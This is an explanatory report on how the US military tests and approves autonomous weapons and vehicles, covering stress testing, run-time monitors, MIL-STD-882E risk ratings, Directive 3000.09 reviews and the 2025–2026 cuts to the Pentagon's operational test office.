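A collection of known failures is a poor test once developers have seen it. Suppose they train 20 versions of a network, each of which handles 80% of dangerous situations, and keep the one that does best on 100 known failures. That version will score about 87%, with the extra 7 points due to luck.

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends keeping test data separate from training data, updating the test data regularly and watching for regressions, where something that used to work no longer does. These steps help, but tests that use new examples of a known kind of failure may still miss a different kind. For example, the patched Go programs resisted the attacks they had trained on but lost to newly trained opponents.

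Testers therefore need to reserve some search methods, as well as some data, for checking repairs. If the developers used adaptive stress testing to guide a repair, an independent team could search the repaired version by safety margin or train a new opponent against it. Before that, it makes sense to rerun the old failures, which takes minutes, and to search for anything the change broke by comparing the two versions. Once the developers receive the failures this team finds, they can tune to those too, so the next change needs another fresh search. For software that changes every week, a short comparison each week and a full search before each release to the forces seem a reasonable compromise.

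MIL-STD-882E includes a task that, if the contract calls for it, requires the contractor to examine every engineering change and software deficiency report for new hazards.

### Narrowing the operating envelope

Suppose 90% of a boat's collisions happen in currents above 2 knots, which it meets on 10% of missions. Banning missions in those currents would prevent 90% of the collisions but rule out 10% of the missions. If the crew can measure the current only to within half a knot, they have to set the limit at 1.5 knots, which might rule out 20% of missions. The margin matters because simulated boundaries can be in the wrong place, as some were at Keyport.

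The Department of Defense guidebook describes task-based certification, in which the military approves a system for a few tasks and adds more as the evidence grows, as it does with human trainees. This is a good way to field something useful early. However, separate approvals don't show that a system is safe when the approved tasks are combined. A boat that is safe at night and safe in a group may still be dangerous in a group at night.

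Restrictions on a system's use work much better against failures caused by weather and terrain than against those caused by an opponent. A force can decide not to sail in strong currents, but it can avoid decoys only by keeping away from the enemy.

### How a run-time monitor works

A run-time monitor checks a simple rule while the complex software does the driving. For the underwater vehicle, the rule could be that there must always be room to stop. The distance it needs is

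v²/2a + vt + e

where v is the vehicle's speed, a is how quickly it can slow down, t is the time between checks and e is the largest likely sonar error. At 2 metres per second, with a deceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared, one check a second and an error of 3 metres, the vehicle needs 20 + 2 + 3 = 25 metres. If an obstacle ahead comes closer than that, the monitor takes control away from the route planner and gives it to a simple backup routine that stops the vehicle.

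This design is attractive because engineers can check the monitor and the backup far more thoroughly than the planner, perhaps even with a formal proof. But the vehicle will also stop in places where the planner would have turned in time, such as a channel that bends 20 metres before a rock.

Needless takeovers by the monitor can cancel its benefit. Suppose the vehicle would collide on one mission in 10,000 without the monitor, and the monitor prevents 99% of those collisions but also takes over needlessly on one mission in 100. Over 100,000 missions, it prevents about ten collisions and interrupts about 1,000 missions that would have gone well. If one needless takeover in 100 ends in the loss of the vehicle, perhaps because the vehicle stops in a shipping lane, the monitor causes about ten losses, as many as the collisions it prevents.

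For this reason, Haugh and colleagues insist that fail-safe systems need their own verification. The hazard analysis of the neural-network aircraft found that the manoeuvre meant to hand control safely from the software to a human might itself be unsafe. In the RAPT simulations, an emergency rule for low fuel sent the underwater vehicle straight through a no-go area.

A monitor also doesn't help if it shares the fault it is meant to catch. If the monitor and the planner use the same sonar and the sonar misses a rock, neither will react, so testers should blind each sensor in turn and see what happens. Some dangers can't be caught by a simple rule. A monitor can easily confirm that a weapon is pointing inside an approved area, but deciding whether a truck belongs to the enemy is as hard for the monitor as for the main software.

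An enemy who learns the 25-metre rule can stop the vehicle by repeatedly putting something in front of it. Testers can look for this weakness by training an opponent that earns points for every takeover it causes, whether or not anything collides. They can report how many takeovers an hour the opponent can force and how long it can delay the mission. Designers could require two sensors to agree before the monitor acts. This would make the monitor harder to fool, but one faulty sensor could then stop it from reacting to a real obstacle.

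### Changing tactics and training

New instructions are quick to issue and need no new software, so they are often the best temporary measure while engineers work on a repair. MIL-STD-882E advises against relying on procedures and training alone for hazards in its two most severe categories. The standby procedure that Patriot commanders introduced after the Tornado shootdown shows why, since by Hawley's account it contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. The procedure needed testing with real crews, just as new software would have needed testing.

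Haugh and colleagues expect that fielding a system successfully will often mean giving up some mission capability for robustness against the worst outcomes. How much to give up depends on the size of the remaining risk and who has the authority to accept it.

### Severity, probability and who may accept the risk

Revision E of MIL-STD-882 dates from 2012. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that the Pentagon amended this revision in September 2023, through Change 1, as part of its work on reducing civilian harm. They also report that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, and that a revision F would follow only if a standards council approved it. GlobalSpec's standards index entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the amended revision E as current. The definitions and numbers below come from the 2012 text.

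A hazard is *catastrophic* if it could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. It is *critical* if it could cause permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, significant but reversible environmental damage, or a loss of at least $1 million. The *marginal* category starts at an injury that makes someone miss a day of work, or a loss of $100,000, and anything smaller is *negligible*. Losing a $20 million uncrewed jet is therefore catastrophic, while losing a $50,000 drone is negligible if it harms nobody. The catastrophic category has no upper limit, so a software fault that could destroy 500 vehicles at once gets the same rating as one that could kill a single person.

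The standard combines severity with probability to give a risk level:

| Probability level | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10% or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1% to 10% | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 0.1% to 1% | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in 1 million to 0.1% | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
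| Improbable | Below 1 in 1 million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, *eliminated*, applies only when the hazard no longer exists. No amount of training or warning can move a hazard there.

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) specifies who may accept each level of risk before anyone is exposed to the hazard. The programme manager can accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and high risks go to the service's acquisition executive. A representative of the users must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* reports that the Air Force renamed its programme executive officers in July 2026. Accepting a risk is separate from the formal decision to buy the system.

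### The drone's risk level

Suppose the drone in the corridor could kill someone when it fails, so the hazard is catastrophic. Each flight covers 100 miles, and each drone makes 100 flights a year for three years. The failure probability is still 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ per flight, but the risk level depends on what the programme counts:

| Probability of failure per | Value | Probability level | Risk level | Who may accept it |
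|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mile | 0.000074% | Improbable | Medium | Programme manager |
| Flight | 0.0074% | Remote | Serious | Programme executive officer |
| Year of one drone's service | 0.74% | Occasional | High | Acquisition executive |
| Life of one drone (300 flights) | 2.2% | Probable | High | Acquisition executive |
| Life of a fleet of 100 drones | 89% | Frequent | High | Acquisition executive |

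The lifetime probability is 1 − (1 − 0.000074)³⁰⁰, or about 2.2%. Measuring the risk over the drone's whole life instead of a single flight raises the hazard by two probability levels, which moves the decision to a more senior official even though the drone is the same. Measuring the risk per mile would leave the decision with the programme manager.

The standard allows all these choices. Its numerical ranges are only examples in a guidance appendix, which lists flight hours, miles driven and the life of one item among the possible bases. The programme must record the definitions it used. The standard's verbal definitions don't determine which basis to use either. They describe a *probable* accident as one that will happen several times in the life of an item, so a 2.2% chance fits *remote* much better, which means unlikely but possible. Someone reading a risk assessment should therefore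 check which basis the probability uses before looking at the colour of the box. The life of the fleet is the most informative basis for a catastrophic failure because it gives the expected number of accidents, here about two.

The test assumptions can also change the risk level. If gusts were slightly correlated, the failure rate would be 1 in 340, and the risk would be high even when counted per flight.

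MIL-STD-882E warns that the failure probability of a single software function is difficult to determine and can't be based on historical data. It therefore sets the amount of checking by the severity of the hazard and how much control the software has. Software that could cause a catastrophe with no chance of intervention needs analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, along with in-depth safety testing. If the programme omits any of this, it has to record the software's contribution to the risk as high. Adding an independent monitor that has time to step in doesn't reduce the work required for a catastrophic hazard. This is sensible, given how monitors can fail, but code analysis will reveal much less about a neural network than about the ordinary software the rule seems to be written for.

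### Testing after fielding

In 1,000 flights on a test range, the drone has only about a 7% chance of failing even once, so the first real failure will probably happen in service. The Department of Defense guidebook calls continuous monitoring crucial, partly because exhaustive testing before deployment is impossible. It also recommends testing after the military has accepted a system, since some vulnerabilities may emerge only in real use.

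Records of near misses can provide evidence sooner. If a monitor logs each takeover with the sensor readings that led to it, engineers can replay those moments in simulation and start new searches from them. A sudden rise in takeovers after a software update would be a warning, even without a crash.

MIL-STD-882E requires the programme office to keep tracking hazards for as long as the system is in use. If an accident or a user's report shows that a known risk is higher than assessed, the right official has to accept the revised risk. But engineers on other programmes may never hear of the fault. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from a law firm, describes a congressional proposal from May 2026 for a Pentagon programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The programme would include protected disclosures, which could help reveal near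 misses that left no wreckage.

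## How do the findings enter an acquisition decision?

Suppose the US Navy is buying an uncrewed patrol boat that hunts for hostile boats in a set area and can fire without asking an operator. Testers search for failures in simulation and find that the boat sometimes fires on a friendly vessel when that vessel's identification equipment has failed and it approaches fast with a low sun behind it. Engineers then reproduce the failure on a test range with the weapon disarmed. The decisions this finding can change depend on who receives it and how the Navy is buying the boat.

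### From the test plan to the production decision

The fullest sequence of tests and reports applies to *major programmes*, the Pentagon's most expensive purchases. The programme manager, who runs the purchase, works with a team of testers on a master test plan. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101, 2024) requires the plan to include simulation to support tests of "infrequent and dangerous conditions" and to explain how testers will assess the safety of critical AI functions. If DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, oversees the programme, it can refuse to approve a plan that leaves these out.

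The developmental testers report the low-sun failure to the programme manager, who can order a repair, restrict the boat's use, delay the next test or ask the right official to accept the risk. The manager has to record the hazard and the chosen remedy. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering also evaluates the developmental testing of autonomous weapons and can raise the failure with the *milestone decision authority*, the official who decides whether the programme enters its next phase. That official doesn't have to follow the Under Secretary's advice.

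The Navy's operational testers then write their own plan. The manual tells them to identify and prioritise cases in which the surroundings might push a system outside its expected limits. The low-sun approach is a clear example, so they should try it with a production-standard boat and an ordinary crew. They must document any unexpected outcome, but they can't cancel the programme. By law, operational testing of a major programme can't start until DOT&E has approved the plan, so the office can delay testing.

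Simulation alone also doesn't count as an operational test under the law. Testers can therefore use a search to decide what to try at sea, but it can't replace the sea trial, however many runs it makes.

After the trial, DOT&E has to state in writing whether the test was adequate and whether the results confirm that the boat is effective and suitable for combat. The report goes to the Secretary of Defense, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, and Congress's defence committees. DOT&E can't veto production, but a major programme can't move from *low-rate initial production*, a first small batch, to full production until the committees have the report.

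The milestone decision authority can then approve full production, approve it on condition that the Navy repairs the fault, keep buying small batches, or delay or cancel the program. The authority records the decision in a signed memorandum. At this stage, a condition with a deadline and a named official is the best way to keep the finding from being overlooked, because a failure that appears only in an annex is easy to forget once the boats are in service.

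### The two senior reviews

Autonomous weapons face further checks under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets without further human input once an operator has switched it on. The patrol boat fits this definition. The underwater vehicle from the earlier examples is unarmed, so the directive doesn't apply to it, even though a collision could kill someone.

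The directive requires rigorous developmental and operational testing of every weapon it covers, whatever the acquisition route. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against adaptive enemies who take realistic countermeasures. The directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure, so a developer can't dismiss a failure just because an enemy caused it.

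The directive sets no numerical limit on failures. It explains that minimising them means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, not avoiding all risk by never firing. This is reasonable, because holding fire can also get people killed, but somebody still has to decide what level is acceptable for each weapon.

Unless a weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding:

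| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows appropriate human judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that operators and commanders can exercise it |
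| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety features are in place, and so is a way to spot changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour |
| Legal review | Preliminary review complete | Full review complete |

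The low-sun failure could have the most effect at the fielding review, because the Navy can't field the boat if any of the three officials refuses. DOT&E isn't one of the three, but it has a representative on the working group that supports them. The directive doesn't specify which test results must accompany a request for approval, so the reviewers may need to ask which failures a search has found.

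A repaired system needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Smaller changes after the first operational test still need tests to confirm that they haven't degraded critical safety features. The directive calls for automated tools, including simulation, whenever feasible, and a search that compares the old and new versions would suit these tests well.

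### Exemptions and waivers

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, don't need the senior reviews. Some non-lethal systems are also exempt, as are operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed uncrewed vehicles. For bases and crewed vehicles, the exemption covers only local defence against sudden or mass attacks.

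A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles would probably be exempt, although Patriots caused the best-documented failures of this kind. The exemption makes sense in that nobody has time to approve each shot during a missile attack, but it removes a check from weapons whose crews have very little time to notice a mistake. The testing requirements still apply. The acquisition rules must also require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

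The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends partly on how a force intends to use them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons could operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous under current policy. It gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone but reportedly need an operator's consent to attack.

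Just Security also describes a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones are allowed to hunt for them individually. Testers could check for this problem by breaking up simulated formations at different moments and counting attacks on tanks that no operator chose. Frequent attacks of this kind would be evidence that the weapon isn't really semi-autonomous and should have had a senior review.

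In cases of urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews. The waiver clause doesn't cover the directive's testing requirements. It sets no expiry date for waivers and no rules for what the Deputy Secretary must record.

### Changes ordered in 2026

The directive may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered a review every year. The directive dates from 2012, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that it had never had a fixed revision cycle. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the rules described here come from the 2023 text.

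The memorandum calls for both faster adoption of AI and rigorous testing, so it doesn't settle whether the new directive will require more testing or less. A week after the memorandum came out, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Secretary of Defense what safeguards would apply if the revision shortened testing or sped up fielding. Congress could also set its own rules, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports one such attempt.

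Manual 5000.101 may change too. The memorandum orders the department to bring its other relevant policies into line and review them every year. It also gave officials until early October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. It isn't clear whether this has led to a revised manual. A May 2025 order required DOT&E, which issued the manual, to cut its staff and drop any functions not required by law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the order in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

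### What operational testers have to do

The December 2024 manual applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including unarmed ones. Its most useful rule for adversarial testing requires operational testers to keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. This set can't share any examples with the data used for training or earlier tests. It must represent real operations, contain unfamiliar examples and allow for false or erroneous inputs, and testers should expand it over time.

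That rule works best for a component that labels images. A search doesn't draw its tests from a fixed collection, so the nearest equivalent is to withhold the search method and its settings from the developers.

The manual also requires testers to examine the AI model as part of the whole system, including the people who use it. They must assess the consequences of errors and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. For the patrol boat, this means checking whether a supervisor would notice the mistake in time to stop the shot.

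Another requirement is to define all the conditions in which the system will operate and build a reasoned case for how it performs across them. The manual's examples of suitable methods are combinatorial testing, fuzz testing (random and unexpected inputs) and differential testing (comparing similar programs). It tells testers to combine live and simulated parts to explore failures safely, and to automate as much as they can. A programme could run a thorough adversarial search to meet these requirements, but many of them can be met without one.

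After a system is fielded, testers must support monitoring, including automated alerts and ways to return to an earlier software version. The programme manager must set the criteria that trigger new tests. DOT&E can approve exceptions to the manual for systems it oversees.

A patrol boat that learned its tactics through reinforcement learning would still need testing under Directive 3000.09, but testers would have no detailed procedure for that part of its software because the manual excludes reinforcement learning. Following the manual anyway would be sensible, since its rules on independent data and monitoring matter just as much for such a boat.

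### How the acquisition route changes the sequence

The Pentagon can also buy weapons through a *middle tier* route, for prototyping or fielding them quickly, or through a route for software that needs frequent updates. The law generally doesn't treat programmes on these routes as major programmes, even when they are expensive. They can therefore go into wide use without the DOT&E report that a major programme needs before full production.

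DOT&E can still choose to oversee middle tier efforts, but in February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. In its 2026 assessment of weapon programmes, GAO found that more of the largest ones were using the middle tier route.

Directive 3000.09 becomes more important on these routes. Its definition of fielding includes middle tier programmes and prototypes once a force makes them available for operational use. If the Navy bought the patrol boat this way and DOT&E didn't oversee it, the senior reviews could be the only time officials outside the Navy had to decide whether the low-sun failure was acceptable. Waiving those reviews would then remove much more protection than it would for a major programme.

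MeriTalk reports GAO's finding that the policies for the faster routes, which cover software and urgent purchases, contained some of the practices leading companies use, such as repeated testing and involving testers early. The policies for major programmes largely lacked them. A finding in a software programme might reach an engineer within days, while one in a major programme might reach Congress but come too late for a cheap repair.

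GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) recommended that the Pentagon and the services rewrite their policies to involve testers in acquisition strategies and require repeated testing. GAO reports that the Pentagon accepted seven of its 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one. Involving testers early would help a lot with adversarial testing, because they could ask for access to the software before the Navy signed the contract.

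The people who receive these findings may also change. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans to discuss the command's proposed acquisition powers with Congress by the end of 2026. A command that could buy its own drones might act on a finding sooner, but it would also be under pressure to field them quickly.

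### What an assurance case does with a finding

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that connects evidence to a claim about a system, usually that it is safe enough for a particular use. Writing one forces engineers to state what each test result is supposed to prove. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends assurance cases but doesn't require them.

The main claim for the patrol boat might be that, in its permitted operating envelope, it will fire on a friendly vessel on fewer than 1 in 100,000 patrols. The argument could rest on these supporting claims:

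- The boat recognises friendly vessels even when their identification equipment has failed.
- A run-time monitor prevents it from firing outside its patrol area.
- The supervisor can stop a mistaken shot in time.

Engineers would attach evidence to each claim, such as sea trials for recognition and a formal proof for the monitor. The low-sun failure is a *counter-example* to the recognition claim. As written, that claim allows no exceptions, so one confirmed failure disproves it, even if the boat recognised every vessel in 400 sea trials.

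The main claim allows some failures, so the engineers also need to know how common this one is. Suppose a friendly vessel with failed equipment approaches out of a low sun on one patrol in 10,000, and the boat fires half the time. That is one wrongful attack in 20,000 patrols, five times the permitted rate. The monitor wouldn't help if the vessel was inside the patrol area. The main claim could hold only if the supervisor stopped more than four in five of these shots.

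The engineers can repair the software and test it again, or narrow the claim to patrols when the sun is high. If they narrow the claim, they also have to change the operating envelope and provide evidence that the restriction works. The boat can calculate the sun's height from its clock and position, so they would also have to test what happens when its satellite navigation fails.

Engineers who already believe a weapon is safe may build an assurance case from evidence for that conclusion and miss a danger that none of its claims address. Adversarial testing is a good remedy if the search team can read the case and choose which claim to attack. A company that both writes the case and chooses the tests has an incentive to avoid testing the weakest claims.

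### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures can support a claim, but the strength of that support depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that the boat has a serious recognition fault, and a search would find such a fault 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the fault exists falls to

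(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%

If the search would find such a fault only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance that the fault exists from 50% to 47%, so the result is almost useless. If a search with an 80% success rate finds nothing and lowers the chance to 17%, a second such search that also finds nothing would lower it to about 4%, but only if its misses were independent of those of the first. Two searches that use a simulator without sun glare will both miss a fault that depends on glare.

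Testers can estimate the search's success rate by planting known faults in copies of the software and counting how many it finds. The estimate may be too high, because people tend to plant faults they already understand.

The report of the patrol boat's search would need roughly this much detail:

| What to report | Example | What it lets a reader judge |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Software release 4.2, unchanged throughout | Whether the result applies to the version the Navy will field |
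| Definition of failure | The weapon fires on a friendly vessel | Which dangerous outcomes didn't count |
| Test space | Ranges for sun height, approach speed, sea state and identification faults | Which conditions the search couldn't reach |
| Method | Adaptive stress testing, followed by a search by safety margin | Which kinds of failure the search tends to miss |
| Budget | 500,000 runs over nine days | How much effort went into it |
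| Simulator | Version 7, accredited for choosing live tests, with glare but no spray | Which failures the simulator couldn't produce |
| Planted faults | Found 48 out of 60 | How likely the search was to find a similar real fault |

The simulator's entry shows that it is accredited only for choosing live tests, so this search can give the safety argument little support. The engineers would need separate accreditation, or much more evidence gathered at sea, before using a search that found no failures to support a safety claim.

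### British and NATO practice

The UK's main policy in this area is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 rules on dependable AI. It covers AI throughout British defence, unlike Directive 3000.09, which covers only weapons. It requires senior officers in each part of the ministry to take responsibility for AI.

British defence standards have long required a *safety case*, an assurance case about safety, for equipment that could kill people. A British patrol boat programme would therefore already have a document that the low-sun failure could contradict, whereas an American programme might have to create one. This advantage depends on somebody updating the safety case when the software changes.

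NATO adopted principles, including reliability, for the responsible use of AI in 2021, but its members test and approve their own weapons. An ally that bought the American boat would need the list of known failures to test and approve it properly. Under Directive 3000.09, foreign sales go through the usual American checks on technology security and disclosure, so the ally might receive the boat without the full list.

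## Do the findings actually change what is bought and fielded?

Test findings have ended at least one American programme for an uncrewed vehicle. The US Navy's Remote Minehunting System was a partly submerged vehicle that towed a sonar to look for mines. The Navy required it to run for an average of 75 hours between serious failures. In 2015 DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, warned that it averaged at most about a third of that. An independent review followed, and in 2016 the Navy stopped buying the vehicle.

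That finding was easy to establish. A vehicle that fails every 25 hours on average has about 12 failures in 300 hours, and one that fails every 75 hours has about four. The probability that the more reliable vehicle would fail 12 or more times by chance is below 1 in 1,000. The Navy had also put its reliability target in writing, so the shortfall was hard to dispute.

No public case appears to connect an adversarial search to a decision to buy, delay or cancel a military autonomous system. The closest cases involve other kinds of test, a repair instead of a purchase, or a civilian vehicle:

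| Problem | How it came to light | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Minehunting vehicle broke down too often | Ordinary reliability trials | Navy stopped buying it |
| Two drone boats collided in July 2025 | Accident during a test | Pentagon unit reportedly paused a contract worth nearly $20 million |
| Unclear handovers between a human and an aircraft's neural network | Structured hazard analysis | Team made 49 changes to its flight test procedures |
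| Patriot's encrypted friend-or-foe query worked poorly | Training exercises | Weakness was still there when the 2003 war began |
| Underwater vehicle made poor decisions near performance boundaries | Adversarial search with RAPT | Team took the scenarios to sea but reported no change to the software |
| Self-driving car got stuck at a roundabout | Simulation tilted towards dangerous traffic | Developers fixed the software |

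The link between a search and a repair is clearest in the last row, but the software was an open-source driving system that no armed force was buying. Patriot is the clearest case of a known weakness that did not lead to changes in time.

The gap may have several causes. If a contractor's engineers fix a fault soon after a search exposes it, no official has to make a decision about it, so a successful search may leave no public trace. Armed forces also have good reason to keep serious faults secret.

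Officials under pressure to field a weapon can also more easily set aside the findings of a search, because a search produces an example of a failure, often with no reliable estimate of how common it is. The minehunting trials produced a failure rate that officials could compare with a requirement, and a measured rate three times worse than the contract allows is harder to dismiss than one strange simulated case.

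### The operational test office since May 2025

DOT&E is the office best placed to insist that somebody deals with such a case, because it doesn't answer to the people running the programme. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's May 2025 order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*.

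GAO's figures add up to 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026, a slight recovery. The naval weapons team fell from 15 posts to six, then rose to eight. The land weapons team fell from 19 to four and had recovered only to five.

The office also oversees fewer programmes, down from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Removing some of them did not reduce oversight, because they had been cancelled or merged. Breaking Defense reports that the office removed others because it decided they no longer needed watching. There were about two programmes on the list per authorised civilian post before the order, nearly six just after it and about four in January 2026. These ratios are rough, since some of the posts are administrative and the count excludes military staff.

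In June 2026 GAO concluded that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes. Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they were covering more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They feared that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

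Those fears deserve some weight, although staff have an interest in defending their own office. GAO's summary names no weapon that reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have caught. That is unsurprising after only a year, because a rare failure could take much longer to appear. The figures cover every kind of weapon, so they don't show how many autonomous systems lost oversight.

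The loss of expertise could matter more for adversarial testing than the drop in staff numbers. Breaking Defense reports that gaps emerged in electronic warfare, among other fields. An officer who doesn't know what an enemy jammer can do can't easily judge whether a simulated one is realistic. If a contractor reported 500,000 simulated missions without a failure, the officer might not notice that the jammer was too weak to cause one.

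Staff also worried that the services could use the middle tier to avoid some operational and live fire tests. In February 2026, the office oversaw only about one in seven middle tier efforts. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require some form of oversight for these programmes.

Congress has pushed back in other ways. According to Counsel Stack's *10 U.S.C. · Chapter 4*, an amendment in the fiscal 2026 defence act makes the Secretary of Defense responsible for requesting enough money for the office to do its job. The order also led to the removal of the office's senior civilian deputies, and Bill Sponsor's contents list for the House's 2027 defence bill includes a section on deputy directors of operational testing.

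### The missing public reports

DOT&E summarises its findings on individual programmes in an annual report, and the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in March. On 30 July the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, found that the files were still on the site on 17 August for anyone who had the addresses, and it has put copies in its own archive.

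The Pentagon called the removal a security measure. According to *Міністерство війни США видалило із сайту розсекречені дані про військові випробування* (2026), ForUA's Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg story, the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted the reports because foreign adversaries could use AI to exploit them.

The concern is reasonable because software can now compare thousands of unclassified paragraphs and pick out weaknesses that several weapons share, even if a single paragraph about a drone's trouble with jamming may reveal little. Removing old links does little to prevent this, because any government that wanted the reports has had years to download them. Withholding future reports would protect more, but it would also do more harm to everyone else who uses them.

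*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes a protest that month from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, who argued that public reports help ensure the military fixes critical deficiencies before someone gets hurt. The law probably supports their position. Under a 2022 amendment, if the annual report is classified or restricted, the office must also give Congress a version that is neither. POGO argues that the removal appears to break a second law, which requires the Pentagon to publish reports of this kind.

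It isn't clear whether the Pentagon has restored the links since August. If it hasn't, cases like the minehunting vehicle will be harder to trace, and engineers on other programmes or allies thinking of buying the same drone will find it harder to learn that a fault existed.

### Promises to change test policy

GAO's separate review of test policy, published in December 2025, supports part of the Pentagon's complaint. GAO found that traditional testing evaluates finished designs, so troops learn a weapon's limits but the testing does little to speed up delivery. However, the auditors don't accept that testers cause most delays. They compare testing to a "canary in the coal mine" because it exposes the unrealistic plans that programmes start with, including optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will perform in tests.

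Besides earlier and repeated testing, the 13 recommendations would give users a continuing say. The responses recorded by GAO in March 2026 were mostly favourable but slow:

| Policy to change | Recommendations | Response | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon test and engineering policy | 3 | Agreed | End of 2026 |
| Air Force test policy | 3 | Partly agreed | End of 2026 |
| Army test policy | 3 | Agreed | End of 2027 |
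| Navy test policy | 3 | Partly agreed with two, rejected one | End of 2027 for two, no date for the third |
| Pentagon acquisition policy | 1 | Agreed | January 2028 |

All 13 were still open at that point. The Navy rejected a requirement for test plans to include a formal process for continuous user feedback. It plans instead to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to their test planning groups, which is a weaker commitment. Users can be the first to notice a dangerous fault. After the boats went idle off California in May 2025, sailors warned that the software configuration could kill someone.

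The recommendation to involve testers early also covers their access to *digital twins*, the detailed computer models that contractors build of their products. Without one, government testers may have to build a cruder simulator or rely on the contractor's own search for failures.

Another order may have the opposite effect. In November 2025, Hegseth told the department to modernise its test infrastructure, but also to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. GAO had finished its draft months earlier, so it didn't assess how the order would affect the problems it had found.

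### AI projects and the Pentagon's own guidelines

In October 2026 the auditors examined the Pentagon's guidelines for "Responsible AI", its name for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Respondents for four projects said that none of the project's requirements matched the guidelines' main principles. Respondents for three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs.

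Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports that three of these projects involved target recognition or seeing through camouflage. Enemies have an obvious reason to attack such software, and its errors could send a weapon towards the wrong people.

A missing requirement makes a test result easier to ignore, though it doesn't prove that a project is unsafe or untested. The minehunting vehicle failed to meet a written numerical requirement. But if a target-recognition project has no requirement for how the software should behave when someone tries to deceive it, a red team can fool the software repeatedly without showing that the contractor has failed to deliver. Uncertainty about monitoring is also a problem, because faults that testing missed will first appear in use.

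Ten selected projects can't show how common these gaps are. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. The report's main conclusions concern coordination and staffing, and it doesn't rank projects by how well they were tested.

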